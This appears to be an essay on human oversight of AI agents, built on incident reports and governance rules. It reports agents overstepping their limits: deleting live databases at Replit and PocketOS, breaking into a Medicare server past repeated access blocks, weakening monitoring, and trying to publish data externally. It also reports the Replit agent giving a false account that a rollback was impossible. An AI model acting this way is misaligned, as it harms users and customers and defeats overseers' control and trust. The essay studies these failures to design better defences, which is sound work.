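The calculation also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A small company can pay $1,000 but might not survive losing $1 million. A company may also overlook losses to its customers. For the largest risks, limiting the worst possible result is therefore safer than relying on an estimate of its probability.

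### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an AI software-building platform, deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin posted that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

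The approval rule evidently existed only as an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Software that required Lemkin's approval before running the command would probably have prevented the deletion. No changes to the live database are allowed during a freeze, so he would have had to read the command but not understand it in detail.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database, which "should never be possible". Narrower access would have prevented this without anyone having to review the agent's actions. The company then began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also worked on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code.

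A backup limited the harm, though Lemkin nearly didn't use it. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. He found that the rollback worked. Masad said Replit had backups that users could restore with one click, NDTV reported. An agent's statement that something is or isn't reversible is therefore poor evidence. A team should practice restoring its data before it needs to, and the software that asks for approval should check for a usable backup itself.

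### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor's coding tool:

1. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a mismatch between login credentials stopped it.
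2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database.
3. To do so, it looked for a token (a password that programs use) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

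The deletion took nine seconds. The volume also contained its own backups, so PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident.

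Crane writes that Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited destructive actions without a request, but neither stopped the agent. An enforced approval prompt might have helped. It would have shown the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, and a developer might have asked why a login problem required deleting anything. But the command didn't show that the volume held live data, so a developer who assumed it belonged to staging could have approved it.

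Crane wants the hosting company to require a confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. This would be safer than a prompt in the coding tool because it would apply however the request reached the host. The message should also describe what the volume contains, or the person might confirm the deletion for the same mistaken reason as the agent.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane says every Railway token had full access, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project, but Railway hadn't made the choice clear. Either way, the agent found a token that could do far more than its purpose required.

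Delayed deletion would have made the mistake easy to repair, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. Abdelwahab sums up the pattern behind the protections Railway already had as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Deletion requests from programs took effect at once, but Railway has since extended the delay to them.

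### An agent in a government server

OpenAI's incident in June 2026 involved research rather than software development, but it was a case where neither a backup nor the user's permission could have helped. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

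OpenAI told the agency in charge, Services Australia, that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and written a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise says in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that the agent isn't believed to have reached personal information.

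According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, so a person could have stopped it at several points if the software had required approval before each attempt to get around a barrier. But OpenAI discovered the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and nobody could supervise that many. Nobody at OpenAI had the authority to approve the break-in either. It would have been better for the software to end the attempt as soon as a site refused access.

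Narrower access would have helped only if OpenAI had designed it carefully. A list of permitted websites might well have included the portal, since it publishes the kind of statistics the agent needed. The agent sent its instructions through the public page, so the list would not have blocked them. OpenAI could have given the agent a saved copy of the public data, or let it download pages but not send instructions to servers.

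A backup could have reversed a deletion, but not the exposure of private files. Quick detection would at least have let Services Australia repair the weakness sooner. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't email the agency until September 10, 83 days after the breach happened. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day.

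### Limiting access and keeping backups

In all three incidents, approval would have helped only if someone noticed the problem. Access limits and backups work even when nobody does, so they can be worth more than approval. A deletion with p = 0.001 and a possible loss of $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000. A careful reviewer with h = 0.4 reduces the expected loss by $400, while a backup that cuts the possible loss to $20,000 reduces it by $980. Once the backup exists, the same review saves only $8, so it probably isn't worth an engineer's time.

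A backup can be this useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. It should be somewhere the agent can't delete it, and recent enough for the team to work from. In Railway's forum discussion *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the company advises keeping an off-site copy of anything important, because storage in the same project disappears if someone deletes the project. Railway is also separating its backups from the volumes they copy.

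Delaying an action is useful only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Two days would have been enough at PocketOS, where customers' work stopped, but might not be enough for a table the company uses only for its annual accounts. The delay also has to apply to every route the agent could take, which Railway's original delay did not.

Access limits can remove a risk completely, but they also stop some legitimate work. An agent that can't write to the live database can't delete invoices, but it also can't correct a wrong one. The agent could prepare the correction and test it on a copy, and a person could then give it access to the live table for a few minutes. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects the agent can reach. These limits reduce the possible harm, but the agent can still make mistakes in those projects.

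The agent must not be able to change its own limits. The database or the hosting company has to enforce them, using an account whose permissions the agent can't extend. A rule in the agent's instructions, or in a settings file it can edit, is not enough. ABC News reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

Actions that send information outside the company need special care because the information can't be retrieved once it's sent. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check stopped it and asked the user what to do. Anthropic now lists sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions that the check should never approve. A user who still wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode, which takes more thought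 than clicking "yes".

### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

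The amount of human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. The article requires specific approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

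The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The current timetable, in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), has two dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate

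Article 14 of the European Commission's *AI Act* generally doesn't cover ordinary software work. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Writing code isn't among them, so the billing export wouldn't need human approval under Article 14.

If a team uses coding agents to build software that sorts job applications, the finished software may need human oversight even though the coding agents don't. The Commission also lists AI tools for managing workers. An orchestrator that assigns tickets only to agents shouldn't count as one, but a company whose orchestrator also assigns work to employees, or judges their performance, should get legal advice. Other laws may still require checks on ordinary code. Meta, for example, doesn't let its automated system merge code subject to financial-reporting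 law.

Singapore's guidance covers software work more directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for any organization that deploys agents, and it names coding assistants as an example. The government launched it on January 22, 2026, as an addition to its existing non-binding guidance, Conventus Law reports. Version 1.5 followed in May. Software teams have no legal duty to follow the framework.

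The framework asks organizations to assess what an agent can do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the agent decides for itself. They should then limit its access to tools and systems, and require human approval at important points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. It describes four levels of involvement:

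| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, and can step in at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or handles failures, such as deleting a database or making a large payment |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit it afterwards |

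A team can choose different levels for different kinds of work. The same coding agent could edit its own copy of the code without approval but have to ask before deleting live invoices.

Official rules can require a checkpoint more easily than they can make it effective. Governance frameworks tend to assume that oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. IMDA partly addresses this by recommending that organizations audit their human oversight regularly and monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a warning sign, but a low override rate, like a low rejection rate, doesn't show how many mistakes people catch. To test this, an organization could occasionally plant a harmful request that can't take effect and see whether reviewers reject it.
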